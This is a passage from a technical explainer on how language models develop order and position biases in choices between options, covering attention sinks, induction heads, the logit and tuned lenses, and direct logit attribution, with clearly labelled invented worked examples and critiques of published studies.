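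In the early layers, the last two places carried about 30–40% of the importance, compared with 20% if it were spread evenly. Their share rose steadily with depth, and in the final layer almost all the importance was at the last word. The share of the first two places peaked in the early layers, at more than 25% in Llama-3-8B and GPT-Neo. Nouns and other content words showed more primacy than function words such as "the" or "of".

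Growing recency need not contradict Wu and colleagues' finding that depth favours early tokens, because the two measurements differ. Wu and colleagues trace information back to the token it came from, whereas conductance measures where the information is at a given layer. The model predicts from the last position only, so the importance has to end up there, whichever word it came from. A profile like this does not show that the model would favour the option listed last. It also comes from next-word prediction in very short passages, with no options to choose between.

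### Attention sinks

Many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token or two of a prompt, even when those tokens carry little meaning. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. According to one explanation, a head's weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to puts the leftover weight on the sinks. Wu and colleagues see the causal mask as the underlying cause. They cite evidence that when every token can attend to all of a fixed block of opening text, sinks form on all the tokens in that block, as their theory predicts.

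Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, tested the role of sinks by ablation, which means removing a component to see what depends on it. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B from scratch to recall lists of 64 nouns. They then disrupted the attention layers in which a head gave the first token an average weight above 0.8. In models that had to recall the whole list, accuracy fell most at the first item and the primacy effect disappeared. In models that had to recall only the last few items, accuracy did not change significantly.

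The intervention affected entire layers, and in the whole-list task recall also declined beyond the first items. But in a control experiment, disrupting attention to other positions harmed recall only around those positions, which makes the attention sinks a more plausible cause. These experiments tested memory for lists rather than choices between options.

In a choice between options, a sink has less scope to produce primacy, unless the prompt begins with one of the options. If the prompt opens with an instruction, the sink is on the instruction and not on the first company. The causal mask prevents the first token's vector from including anything that comes later, so whatever a head copies from it is the same whether Microsoft or Nvidia comes first. Within a single head, extra weight on the sink reduces the weights on both companies by the same factor, leaving their ratio unchanged. A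 sink may change how strongly a head responds to the options, but something else has to distinguish the first from the second.

### What training adds

In the experiments by Salvatore and colleagues, the direction of the bias depended on the training task. Models that learned to recall a whole list in any order tended to start with its first items. Models that learned to recall between one and seven items from the end did best on the most recent items. After training on both tasks, the GPT-2 models recalled the beginning and end of the list better than the middle. Llama 3.2 1B recalled nearly everything, but it began its recall at either the start or the end of the list.

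Architecture also mattered. On the whole-list task, T5, an encoder-decoder model that reads its input in both directions, showed no primacy, while a recurrent network, which processes tokens one at a time, showed strong primacy. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (Morita, 2025) found primacy in a model without attention that was trained to detect whether a number had appeared in a list. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, showed none on the same task. So a model can favour early items without attention, but processing a list in order does not always lead to primacy.

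Wu and colleagues varied where the matching item appeared in the training data. When it was always either first or last, networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends and did worst in the middle, while networks with only a causal mask learned to favour the beginning but not the end. The dip in the middle did not appear when the training data favoured no position. This is compatible with the U-shape that Chowdhury found before training, because Chowdhury measured influence and Wu and colleagues measured accuracy.

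Training on natural text may also produce a position bias. Wu, quoted in MIT's *Unpacking the bias of large language models* (2025), notes that the earlier and later words in a sentence often matter more, so a bias that suits text generation can harm ranking or retrieval. This plausibly explains how ordinary training produces order effects, but the experiments used synthetic data and do not establish it for large models.

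Models may also learn where correct answers tend to be. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, asked ten language models to write four-option quiz questions on school subjects and news articles, and five vision-language models to write them about images. Llama models often put the correct answer at "A", Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at "B", and Gemini models at "B" or "C". Almost all the models used "D" too rarely. When Tang and colleagues removed the letters, the correct answers shifted towards the first position, so the letters had partly hidden a preference for it.

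Before the model had written any options, classifiers using only its internal vectors at the end of the question predicted the position of the answer better than chance. Tang and colleagues then took 200 questions for which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had put the answer at "A", and added a vector pointing from "A" towards "B" just before the end of the question. At the most effective layer, the answer moved to "B" in just over 22% of cases.

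These results show that models have expectations about answer slots, and the similarity within model families suggests that these come from training. But Tang and colleagues did not examine the training data, and writing a question is a different task from answering one. The preferences in the two tasks also don't always match. In the MMLU measurements by Li, Li and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B with worked examples did far better when the correct answer was at "A" than at "B", whereas the larger Qwen3 models that Tang and colleagues tested preferred "B" when writing questions. A learned prior over slots could therefore cause an order effect, or a label bias such as GPT-2's preference for "A", but researchers need to show this in the answering task itself.

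### Heads that respond to first mention or repetition

Training can also produce individual heads that are sensitive to order. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) identifies a candidate in GPT-2 Small. The test sentences introduced Mary and John, mentioned each of them again, and ended with John giving a drink to someone, so the correct next word was "Mary". The model's logit difference in favour of the correct name was larger when that name came first. Head 2 in layer 2 attended mostly to whichever name the sentence introduced first, while another candidate head attended to both about equally.

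This task resembles a choice between two options, although the prompt does not present the names as options or ask for a decision. The evidence for the head's role in the order effect is mainly its attention pattern, which shows where the head draws information from but not how much of the order effect would remain without the head.

Copying could also cause order effects. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and make it more likely to come next. Suppose a prompt contains two similar sentences, each recommending a different system, and the model has to answer in the same wording. An induction head could promote either system, and it would cause primacy if it copied more strongly from the earlier sentence.

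*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tested how copying depends on position. Each prompt repeated one token several times among random ones and ended with that same token. The researchers averaged the models' predictions over 5,000 such prompts. All seven models, including three built on state-space or recurrent designs, gave extra probability to the tokens that had followed the repeated one, but the favoured position varied. Mistral copied more from late repetitions and Falcon-Mamba from early ones. Gemma 2 favoured the middle when there were few repetitions and the end when there were many.

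Removing the strongest induction heads from the four transformers reduced copying more than removing random heads did in 13 of 16 comparisons. The changes in probability were very small, at most about 0.0002 larger than those from removing random heads. The study shows that copying can vary with position, in either direction. It doesn't show that copying causes order effects in choices, because the prompts contained no meaningful options.

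The Gemma 4 study, *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, tests the idea on actual choices. Each prompt contained two short passages that recommended different words, followed by a question about which to use. Averaged over 13 word pairs, the model favoured the word in the first passage in all ten prompt formats. The position term ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 depending on the wording alone, which means a 54% to 71% probability of choosing the first of two otherwise equal words. In one format, presenting a passage as an official guideline or a recent update had a larger effect (1.05) than position (0.27).

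In some formats, the same short phrase came just before each answer word, giving a copying head something to match. If such matches caused the primacy, removing the phrase should have weakened it. Instead, the position term rose from 0.49 to 0.88 under neutral headings. Under headings that described the source, it fell from 0.68 to 0.57, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

The study concludes that short copying cues do not cause Gemma 4's primacy. This is reasonable for the phrases it tested, but other copying remains possible because longer stretches of repeated text also give induction heads material to match. Without a cue phrase, the position term was 0.88 when the two passages were identical apart from the answer word, and 0.64 when their wording differed. This comparison is imperfect because the study averaged the differently worded passages over two arrangements of the wording,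 while identical passages allow only one. The study also measured only the model's outputs. A more direct test would be to remove Gemma 4's induction heads and see whether the position term shrinks.

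## Following the preference through the layers with the logit lens

The content and position terms measured so far describe the model's final output. With the logit lens, an investigator can calculate both after every layer and see at what depth an order effect becomes readable as a preference between the two answers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe the lens as the model with its remaining layers set to add nothing, so that the final normalisation and output matrix act directly on an intermediate residual stream. For Microsoft ($X$) and Nvidia ($Y$), the logit difference after layer $\ell$ is

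$$d^{\ell}=(\mathbf{w}_X-\mathbf{w}_Y)\cdot\mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{x}^{\ell}_T)$$

where $\mathbf{w}_X$ and $\mathbf{w}_Y$ are the rows of $W_U$ for the first token of each ticker and $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}_T$ is the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. The procedure is:

1. Run the prompt with Microsoft first and save the residual stream at the last token after every layer. Do the same with Nvidia first.
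2. Calculate $d_1^{\ell}$ and $d_2^{\ell}$, both as Microsoft minus Nvidia.
3. Combine them into the content and position terms at each layer.
4. Repeat for many pairs of companies and plot the averages against depth.

At the last layer, both curves must match the terms measured from the model's output. If they don't, the code has probably skipped the normalisation or saved the wrong layer.

The tickers' first tokens also have to differ, or their logit difference is always zero. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which uses lenses at the last prompt token to follow competing answers, discards any token that two candidates share. The model also has to begin its answer with one of the tickers. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that three Qwen3 judges began with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, compared with under 3% for Llama-3.1-8B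 and Phi-3.5-mini. On the 924 pairs where a judge did not begin with a verdict, swapping the responses flipped a verdict forced from the first-token logits 89.7% of the time, but flipped the verdict the judge went on to write 47.5% of the time. On prompts like these, part of the order effect traced with a lens would come from the measurement itself.

The following figures, invented for a 32-layer model, end at the same values as the earlier example.

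| After layer | $d_1$ (Microsoft first) | $d_2$ (Microsoft second) | Content | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 24 | 1.3 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 32 | 1.8 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Most of the order effect becomes readable between layers 16 and 24. The 0.5 at layer 8 is the same in both orders, so it isn't early primacy, though it could look that way from the first prompt alone.

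That 0.5 may not reflect a preference for Microsoft either. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens systematically gives some tokens more probability than the final layer does. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, this bias was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by only 0.0068 bits. A constant bias towards "MSFT", like a built-in preference for a word, affects only the content term, so the position curve is more reliable than the content curve in the early and middle layers.

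### Logits, probabilities and ranks

Probabilities are a poor choice for intermediate layers because the softmax spreads them over the whole vocabulary. Suppose an unrelated token at some middle layer has a logit of 20, while "MSFT" has 11.2 and "NVDA" has 10. The tickers then have probabilities of at most about 0.00015 and 0.00005, which would both look like zero on a plot. Their logit difference is still 1.2, as large as the final position term in the example. A plot of probabilities would make the preference seem to appear suddenly, at whatever depth the tickers overtook the unrelated tokens. Applying the softmax to the two tickers alone avoids this.

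The usual lens display has the same drawback. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as a heatmap with the most probable token and one number in each cell. The tickers may not appear in any cell until late in the network, even if the difference between them has been growing for many layers.

A token's rank is its position when the vocabulary is sorted from highest logit to lowest. The ticker with the higher logit has the better rank, so we can safely count how often the first-listed company ranks above the second. The average difference in rank is harder to interpret because it depends heavily on how many other tokens have logits close to those of the tickers. Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, and where many of them have similar logits, a difference of 0.05 could span thousands of ranks. At the last layer, two tickers ranked first and second could be six logits apart.

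Logit differences are the best default, although their scale also varies with depth. If a position term grows from 0.1 to 1.2, part of that growth may come from a wider spread of all logits in later layers. Dividing the term by the standard deviation of the logits at each layer would show how much of the growth is specific to the two tickers.

### When a learned correction helps

The logit lens assumes that every layer represents tokens the same way as the final layer. According to Belrose and colleagues, the lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 but fails for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the token the model had just read. At the end of the investment prompt, that would be a punctuation mark or the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

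Their tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer, called a translator:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(\mathbf{x})=W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell\,\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_\ell)$$

Training keeps the model's own weights fixed and adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $\mathbf{b}_\ell$ on ordinary text so that the resulting predictions match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. Because the target is the model's output rather than the correct answers, training does not reward the translator for learning facts that the model lacks. The offset $\mathbf{b}_\ell$ is the same in both orders, so it largely cancels out of the position term, and any change to the position curve comes mainly from the matrix.

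The tuned lens had much less token bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better. In a causal check on Pythia 410M, Belrose and colleagues erased the directions in the residual stream that most influenced the lens. Directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model (rank correlation 0.89). A full set of translators took less than an hour to train on a machine with eight A40 GPUs. Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, so a chat model may not need its own translators.

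The correction is most useful when the plain lens produces nonsense until the last few layers. For some models and questions, it makes little difference. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) found that on easy comparisons, a judge's verdict became readable at the same depth with the plain and corrected lenses.

Training each layer to predict the final output also carries a risk. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) relays the criticism that a tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer when the model is working through unspoken intermediate steps. An early position term in a tuned lens might therefore mean only that the layer contains information that predicts the order effect, which the model has not yet turned into a preference. If the plain lens works at all, comparing the two curves helps identify this problem.

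The Jacobian lens, introduced by Anthropic in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaces the trained translator with the average effect of small changes at layer $\ell$ on the final residual stream:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{x}^{L}_{t'}}{\partial \mathbf{x}^{\ell}_{t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts and, within each, the current position $t$ and all later positions $t'$. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The method is meant to recover concepts that the model is disposed to mention at some point, so a high score for "MSFT" could mean that the model will discuss Microsoft, not that it will choose it. The output is also noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. Ready-made Jacobian lenses exist for some Qwen and Llama models, but a lens fitted to one version of a model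 may not suit another. *Silent Dissent* refitted the lens for Gemma because the available one came from the base model, not the instruction-tuned version. For the plain logit lens, *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) provides an open toolkit that supports Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1.

### Order effects in Qwen2.5's investment choices

Dimino and colleagues applied a logit lens to the kind of investment question used as an example here. They tested the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on 18 large US technology and media companies, which form 153 pairs, or 306 counting both orders. Each ordered pair appeared under ten investment criteria (such as growth, dividends and risk) and in two templates. A system message cast the model as a conservative, moderate or aggressive adviser, or gave no style. With three repetitions, this makes $306\times10\times2\times4\times3=73{,}440$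 observations. This appears to be the count for one model, since the product has no factor for the three model sizes.

Dimino and colleagues measured the order effect as a company's probability when listed first minus its probability when listed second, counting only the two tickers. The table gives their estimate of the typical shift, in percentage points, for the first template with no adviser style. Positive values mean that a company was more likely to be chosen when listed first (primacy).

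| Criterion | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESG | 76.5 | 49.3 | −2.0 |
| Sentiment | 82.7 | 35.2 | −2.1 |
| Technical | 82.7 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Fundamental | 81.4 | 82.7 | 7.9 |
| Growth | 74.6 | 36.5 | 0.0 |
| Innovation | 64.9 | 23.1 | 0.0 |
| Risk | 62.1 | 31.9 | 28.1 |
| Dividend | 68.1 | 59.0 | 0.0 |
| Sector leadership | 75.2 | 46.7 | 0.0 |
| Generic | 72.5 | 50.8 | 0.0 |

The two smaller models strongly favoured the first-listed company under every criterion. Their effect sizes, calculated from a signed-rank test, ranged from 0.82 to 0.87. The maximum for samples of this size is about 0.87, reached when every difference has the same sign, so almost every comparison must have shifted towards the first-listed company.

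In the 14B model, most of the shifts were close to zero, but its position terms may still be present. The shifts are differences in probability, which stay small when the content term is large, and larger models may have stronger preferences between well-known companies. Nine of the ten effects in the 14B column are statistically significant, including five of the six that round to 0.0, which fits this explanation. Reporting logit differences would have shown whether the position terms remained.

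Risk questions were the main exception, with a shift of 28.1 points at 14B. Dimino and colleagues suggest that ambiguous terms such as "volatility" and "exposure" make the model rely on position. But the estimate for risk fell to 6.3 points with the second template (though the interval is wide, from 0.9 to 34.0) and to 0.0 with the conservative adviser. Under some wordings, the model may have only weak preferences about which company manages risk better, so a modest position term has a visible effect.

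The paper also concludes that the conservative style amplifies order effects, plausibly by encouraging primacy. The effect sizes rise for most criteria under this style, but they mainly measure how consistent the direction of the effect is. In percentage points, nine of the ten conservative estimates lie between −1.3 and 0.3. The tenth, for growth, is −48.8, a strong recency effect and the largest shift reported for the 14B model.

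### What the Qwen2.5 lens results can support

Dimino and colleagues then looked for the order effect inside the models. Using what they call direct logit attribution, they projected the residual stream at every layer and token position through the output matrix and took the difference between the two tickers' logits. The highest tenth of these scores fell mostly in layers 12 to 24 of the two smaller models, which have 28 layers, and layers 32 to 48 of the 14B model, which has 48. Most were also in the second half of the prompt. From this, they conclude that order effects concentrate in the middle-to-late layers, at the tokens where the options appear.

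This analysis applies the logit lens to the running total at each position. Unlike direct logit attribution, it does not divide the final logit difference into contributions. At the last token, the running total shows a preference between the answers, but at earlier tokens it shows what the model would predict next in the prompt. In the first template, for instance, the second company follows "Between", the first company and "and". The word after "and" is likely to be a company other than the first, so the lens may favour the second ticker at "and", before the model has reached the question. A model with no order effect could produce the same pattern.

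The concentration in later layers is also weaker evidence than it seems. Taking the highest tenth of scores always yields some locations, however small the effect. And the formula as printed omits the final normalisation. Since residual vectors tend to grow with depth, later layers would then score higher even if their preference between the tickers were no stronger.

A second analysis addresses the question more directly by comparing the ranks of the two tickers at the last token in each layer. Because the data include every pair in both orders, the companies' own merits and any constant token bias cancel out of the average rank difference. That average was near zero in the early layers and moved away from zero after about layer 20 in the smaller models and around layers 35 to 40 in the largest. This is reasonable evidence that the order effect becomes readable at the last token about 70%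 to 80% of the way through the network.

The direction of the effect is less clear. According to the paper, the ranks favour the first company in the 1.5B model and slightly favour the second in the 7B and 14B models. The 7B result conflicts with that model's behavioural results. When a company moved to first place, its probability typically rose for each of the ten criteria, and by 50 percentage points or more for several. A rise of more than 50 points means the model must choose the first-listed company in both orders. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's actual output, so the first company should win there more often than the second.

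A single reversed label cannot explain the conflict in both models. The paper defines the rank difference as the first ticker's rank minus the second's, and describes a negative value as the second ticker outranking the first. With ranks counted from the top, a negative value means the first outranks the second. But correcting this for every model would make the 1.5B model's ranks favour the second company, even though its choices show equally strong primacy. Comparing the lens at the last layer with each model's actual choices would show where the error lies.

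Similarly, the paper attributes the earlier bias in the second template to the options coming before the criterion. But as printed, the first template opens with the options, which are two companies, and the second opens with the criterion and ends with the companies. Either the labels were swapped somewhere or the explanation is wrong, so the study's comparisons between templates are hard to use.

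To find the attention heads involved, Dimino and colleagues set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured the change in the logit difference. The share of highest-scoring heads that were the same in both templates was 39.5% for the 1.5B model, 45.7% for the 7B model and 41.8% for the 14B model. They identify five "universal positional bias heads" in each of the two smaller models and 13 in the largest. Those in the 1.5B model are in layers 16 to 22, and those in the 14B model are in layers 25 to 36. In the 7B model, four are in layers 17 to 23 and one is in the first layer.

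If each set contained a tenth of the heads, two random sets would share about 10% of their members, so the overlap is well above chance. But more than half of the heads differ between templates, which doesn't fit the paper's claim that the same heads are responsible regardless of wording.

It is also unclear whether these heads respond to order. Removing a head that supplies information in Microsoft's favour changes the logit difference whichever company comes first. Averaging the signed changes over both orders would cancel that contribution and leave the head's effect on the position term. Selecting heads that often exceed a threshold does not isolate this effect, and could equally pick out heads that copy tickers or compare companies. The early head in the 7B model needs particular caution because zeroing a head in the first layer may disrupt everything that follows. Identifying any of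 these as a position head would require an experiment showing that removing it reduces the order effect more than removing random heads does.

### Information the lens cannot read

Even a correctly applied lens detects only information that already favours particular output tokens. Suppose that a middle layer marks Microsoft's tokens as "listed first", and a later head uses the mark to select which ticker to copy. The lens at the last token would show no position term until the head copied the ticker, although order had already determined the answer. Wong and colleagues' results suggest a similar gap for lettered questions, because they could recover the winning option at the line breaks between options, which a lens at the last token doesn't read. Wiegreffe and colleagues add that hidden states can promote a token through directions that the output matrix doesn't read.

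*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) measures this blind spot on 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's past tense, in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each task, Nadaf took the average residual vector on prompts with worked examples, subtracted the average on prompts without examples, and added the difference to the residual stream of new prompts. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, this made the model perform the task above a 10% threshold, although the logit lens did not reveal the correct answer at any layer of the unmodified model. The reverse, a readable answer but an ineffective vector, occurred in only three. The vectors worked best when added at layers 2 to 8, but answers generally became readable only at layers 28 to 32.

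In a separate check, a simplified tuned lens that could rescale and shift each dimension but not mix dimensions closed only one of 14 such gaps. A small nonlinear classifier recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, so the information was present in at least half of them in a form the lens could not decode. These tasks were not choices between options, but pairwise judges show a similar delay. Mukherjee and Sitaram could change a typical judge's verdict at layers well before those where a lens could decode it.

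Trained classifiers can detect some of what the lens misses. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) used linear probes on the residual stream before the verdict to predict whether a judge would change its answer when the responses were swapped. The probes worked for all four judges tested and transferred from one benchmark to another. A judge flips when the position term outweighs the content term, so a probe could succeed by recognising close comparisons without detecting anything about order. The paper claims only that the activations predict flips, not that the judge uses that information.

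## Dividing the preference among heads and MLPs with direct logit attribution

The logit lens shows how far a preference has developed after each layer, but not which components produced it. In the invented 32-layer example, the position term grew from 0.1 to 0.9 between layers 16 and 24. With 32 heads per layer, any of 256 heads and eight MLPs could have contributed to that growth. Direct logit attribution splits the final logit difference into a contribution from each head and MLP.

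### One term for every head and MLP

If the output matrix acted directly on the sum that makes up the final residual stream, it could score each component's output separately and the scores would add up. The final normalisation comes in between. In Llama and Qwen models it is

$$\mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{x})=\frac{\boldsymbol{\gamma}\odot\mathbf{x}}{\sigma(\mathbf{x})}$$

where $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ is a vector of learned weights, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $\sigma(\mathbf{x})$ is the root mean square of the entries of $\mathbf{x}$. Since $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector, it depends on every component at once. The solution is to record $\sigma$ during the run and treat it as a constant, which makes the normalisation linear. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the same step for LayerNorm, the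 version that GPT-2 uses. The logit difference then becomes

$$d=\frac{1}{\sigma}\left[\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}^{0}_T+\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{a}^{\ell,h}_T+\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{m}^{\ell}_T\right)\right],\qquad \mathbf{u}=\boldsymbol{\gamma}\odot(\mathbf{w}_X-\mathbf{w}_Y)$$

Each term measures how far one component's output points towards Microsoft's ticker and away from Nvidia's. The terms add up to exactly $d$, which is a useful check on the code.

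LayerNorm also subtracts the average entry, which is linear, and adds a fixed vector. That vector contributes the same amount in both orders, so it affects only the content term. The last token's embedding is also the same in both orders. Apart from small differences in $\sigma$ between the two runs, the whole position term must therefore come from heads and MLPs.

To study an order effect, we calculate each component's term in both orders and combine the two values into a content term and a position term. The table divides the running example's 1.8 and −0.6 among the components, again with invented figures.

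| Component | Microsoft first | Microsoft second | Content | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head a | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Head b | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| All MLPs | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Everything else | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Total | 1.8 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Seven eighths of head a's 0.8 came from Microsoft's place in the list, although the first column alone would suggest that the head is the main source of the model's preference for Microsoft. A head that contributed 0.8 in both orders would have the same value in that column but no part in the order effect. The remaining components contribute only −0.1 in the first column, but their position term is −0.2, so they partly offset the primacy effect from the other components.

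### How far to trust the terms

Treating $\sigma$ as a constant causes no error in the sum, but a component's term generally differs from the amount that would disappear without the component, because removing it changes $\sigma$ and so rescales everything that remains. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared each GPT-2 Small head's attribution score with its direct effect, found by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and recalculating the normalisation. Across 1,000 passages, the average gap between the two was 49% of the average direct effect, compared with zero in a copy of the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm.

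That study scored single tokens, and the error is probably smaller for a logit difference. Suppose removing head a shrinks $\sigma$ by 5%. The remaining logit difference of 1.0 grows to about 1.05, so the head's direct effect is 0.75 instead of 0.8. Suppose instead that a single answer has a logit of 15.8, of which the head supplies 0.8. The same rescaling raises the remaining 15.0 to almost 15.8, so the head's direct effect is almost zero.

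*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) scored components without normalisation in its main analysis, and a check against measured direct effects gave largely similar results. The differences were mainly in magnitude, so the ranking of components may be more reliable than their exact shares.

More seriously, the method counts only what a component adds directly to the final vector. An early head that only marks which company came first scores zero, while head a, which uses the mark, gets the full 0.7. The MLPs' position term of 0.4 also depends on information that heads brought to the last token. A large position term makes a component worth testing by intervention, but attribution scores agree only weakly with the effect of removing a head.

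### Splitting a head's term by the tokens it reads

A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so its term splits further, into one part for each position it reads:

$$c^{\ell,h}_j=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,A^{\ell,h}_{Tj}\;\mathbf{u}\cdot W^{\ell,h}_{OV}\,\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\ell-1}_j$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\ell-1}_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ after the layer's input normalisation. Each part is an attention weight multiplied by a score for what the head copies from that position. An MLP's term can't be split this way because the MLP reads only the last token.

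This is a sounder way to connect a choice to places in the prompt than applying the logit lens at those places, as Dimino and colleagues did, because it measures how much each position contributes, through a given head, to the answer at the last token. For head a, the split might look like this:

| Tokens that head a reads | Microsoft first | Microsoft second | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-listed company | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.85 |
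| Second-listed company | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.70 |

In both orders, the head mostly copies from the first-listed company, and what it copies favours that company. The attention weights and the copied vectors can together show why. If the first-listed company gets weights of 0.6 and 0.5 in the two orders, while the second-listed company gets 0.1 and 0.2, the head attends by position. If the two companies get about equal weight, the difference must come from the vectors the head copies. Attention weights alone would not reveal this second possibility, or which answer the copied information supports.

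The split identifies the position a head reads, which isn't always where the information came from. When Nvidia comes second, its vector may already include information from Microsoft's tokens, so part of the −0.2 could depend on them.

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) proposes a correction that estimates each original token's share of the vector at each position, then uses those shares to trace the logit contributions back to the tokens. In the paper's example, two positions add 10 and 4 logits to the next word. An earlier word makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so it contributes $10\times\tfrac12+4\times\tfrac14=6$ logits. The calculation assumes that each vector is a weighted average of the vectors in the layer below, which is only an approximation.

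They tested both versions on sentences where grammar determines the next word. After "A report about the Impressionists", for example, the verb should be "has" because "report" is singular. Both identified the deciding word better than methods based on gradients or on deleting words, and the corrected version did better than the plain split when the deciding word was far from the verb. The plain split may be adequate for a short investment prompt, but they judged the splits by agreement with grammar rules rather than by intervening on the positions.

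### GPT-2's preference for "A"

Li and Gao used a related analysis to explain why GPT-2 so often answers "A". They tested four GPT-2 models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on five sets of lettered questions. Two were standard benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA. One, from BIG-bench, asked about the order of three objects. The other two adapted tasks that GPT-2 normally does well, deciding who receives an object in a sentence and choosing an end year later than a given start year. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model chose "A", which was never the correct answer.

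| Dataset (options) | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient of an object (2) | 45.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Order of objects (3) | 63.0 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 17.0 |
| End year (4) | 32.1 | 95.0 | 99.5 | 98.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (4) | 54.6 | 91.6 | 97.6 | 69.9 |
| CommonsenseQA (5) | 34.8 | 81.5 | 99.6 | 97.7 |

The models still chose "A" 65% to 100% of the time when Li and Gao filled the prompts with random words or strings of characters instead of meaningful questions.

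To locate the source of the preference for "A", they measured how much each MLP's output at the last token contributed to the logit of "A" minus the logit of the correct letter, using only questions that the model had answered with "A". The MLPs that raised this difference most were in layer 9 of 12 in GPT-2 Small, layer 20 of 24 in Medium, layer 34 of 36 in Large, and layers 37, 38 and 44 of 48 in XL, counting from zero. The last one or two MLPs in each model lowered the difference, but not by enough to change the answer. These MLPs need not identify the correct answer, since lowering "A" relative to every other letter would produce the same result. In some newer models, late MLPs raise the logits of all the answer letters alike, an effect that cancels out when one logit is subtracted from another.

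As printed, the formula normalises each component's output separately, so the scores do not add up to the final logit difference. Direct logit attribution would divide all outputs by the same $\sigma$. With separate normalisation, a small output can score as highly as a large one that points in the same direction. This may explain why the paper's "full circuit" for GPT-2 Small is so large. It includes 44 of the model's 144 heads and all 12 MLPs, even the last one, which passed the selection threshold 0.0% of the time.

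Li and Gao then divided the selected MLPs further. An MLP's output is a sum of value vectors, which are the rows of its second matrix, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the prompt:

$$\mathbf{m}^{\ell}_T=\sum_n k^{\ell,n}_T\,\mathbf{v}^{\ell,n}$$

They took the ten vectors with the largest contributions, measured as the size of the coefficient times the length of the vector, and kept those that favoured "A" over the correct letter by more than 4. The next table lists the main ones and the tokens each promotes most, merging versions of a token with and without a leading space.

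| Model | Layer, vector | How often identified | Most promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9, 1853 | 100% | The, This, A, There, It |
| Small | 9, 2859 | 61.8% | A, In, The, opening bracket, line break |
| Medium | 20, 3713 | 79.3% | a, an, another, something, A |
| Large | 34, 1541 | 100% | A, An, Aires, Ae, ierrez |
| XL | 44, 4967 | 98.0% | A, a, AIN, aic, acebook |
| XL | 38, 4191 | 100% | a, an, of, comma, and |

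Li and Gao scored attention heads in the same way and selected two per model. In GPT-2 Small, these were head 1 in layer 8 and head 8 in layer 10. On an example question, both attended more from the last token to the letter "A" than to the correct letter "B". This is compatible with the heads copying "A", but Li and Gao did not split the heads' scores by source position, which would have shown how much of the preference came from the "A" token.

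### A letter, an article or a place in the list

The vectors point more towards a preference for particular tokens than for the first choice, which is how Li and Gao describe the bias. The preference is also not always for "A" as an option letter. The main vector in GPT-2 Small promotes words that begin English sentences, and the one in GPT-2 Medium promotes articles and similar words. The models' predictions suggest the same. On one question about three books, GPT-2 Small gave "A" a probability of 17.1%, followed by "The" (8.8%), "On" (3.5%) and "I" (3.0%). The correct letter, "B", had 0.9%. The model may have been starting a sentence instead of choosing an option.

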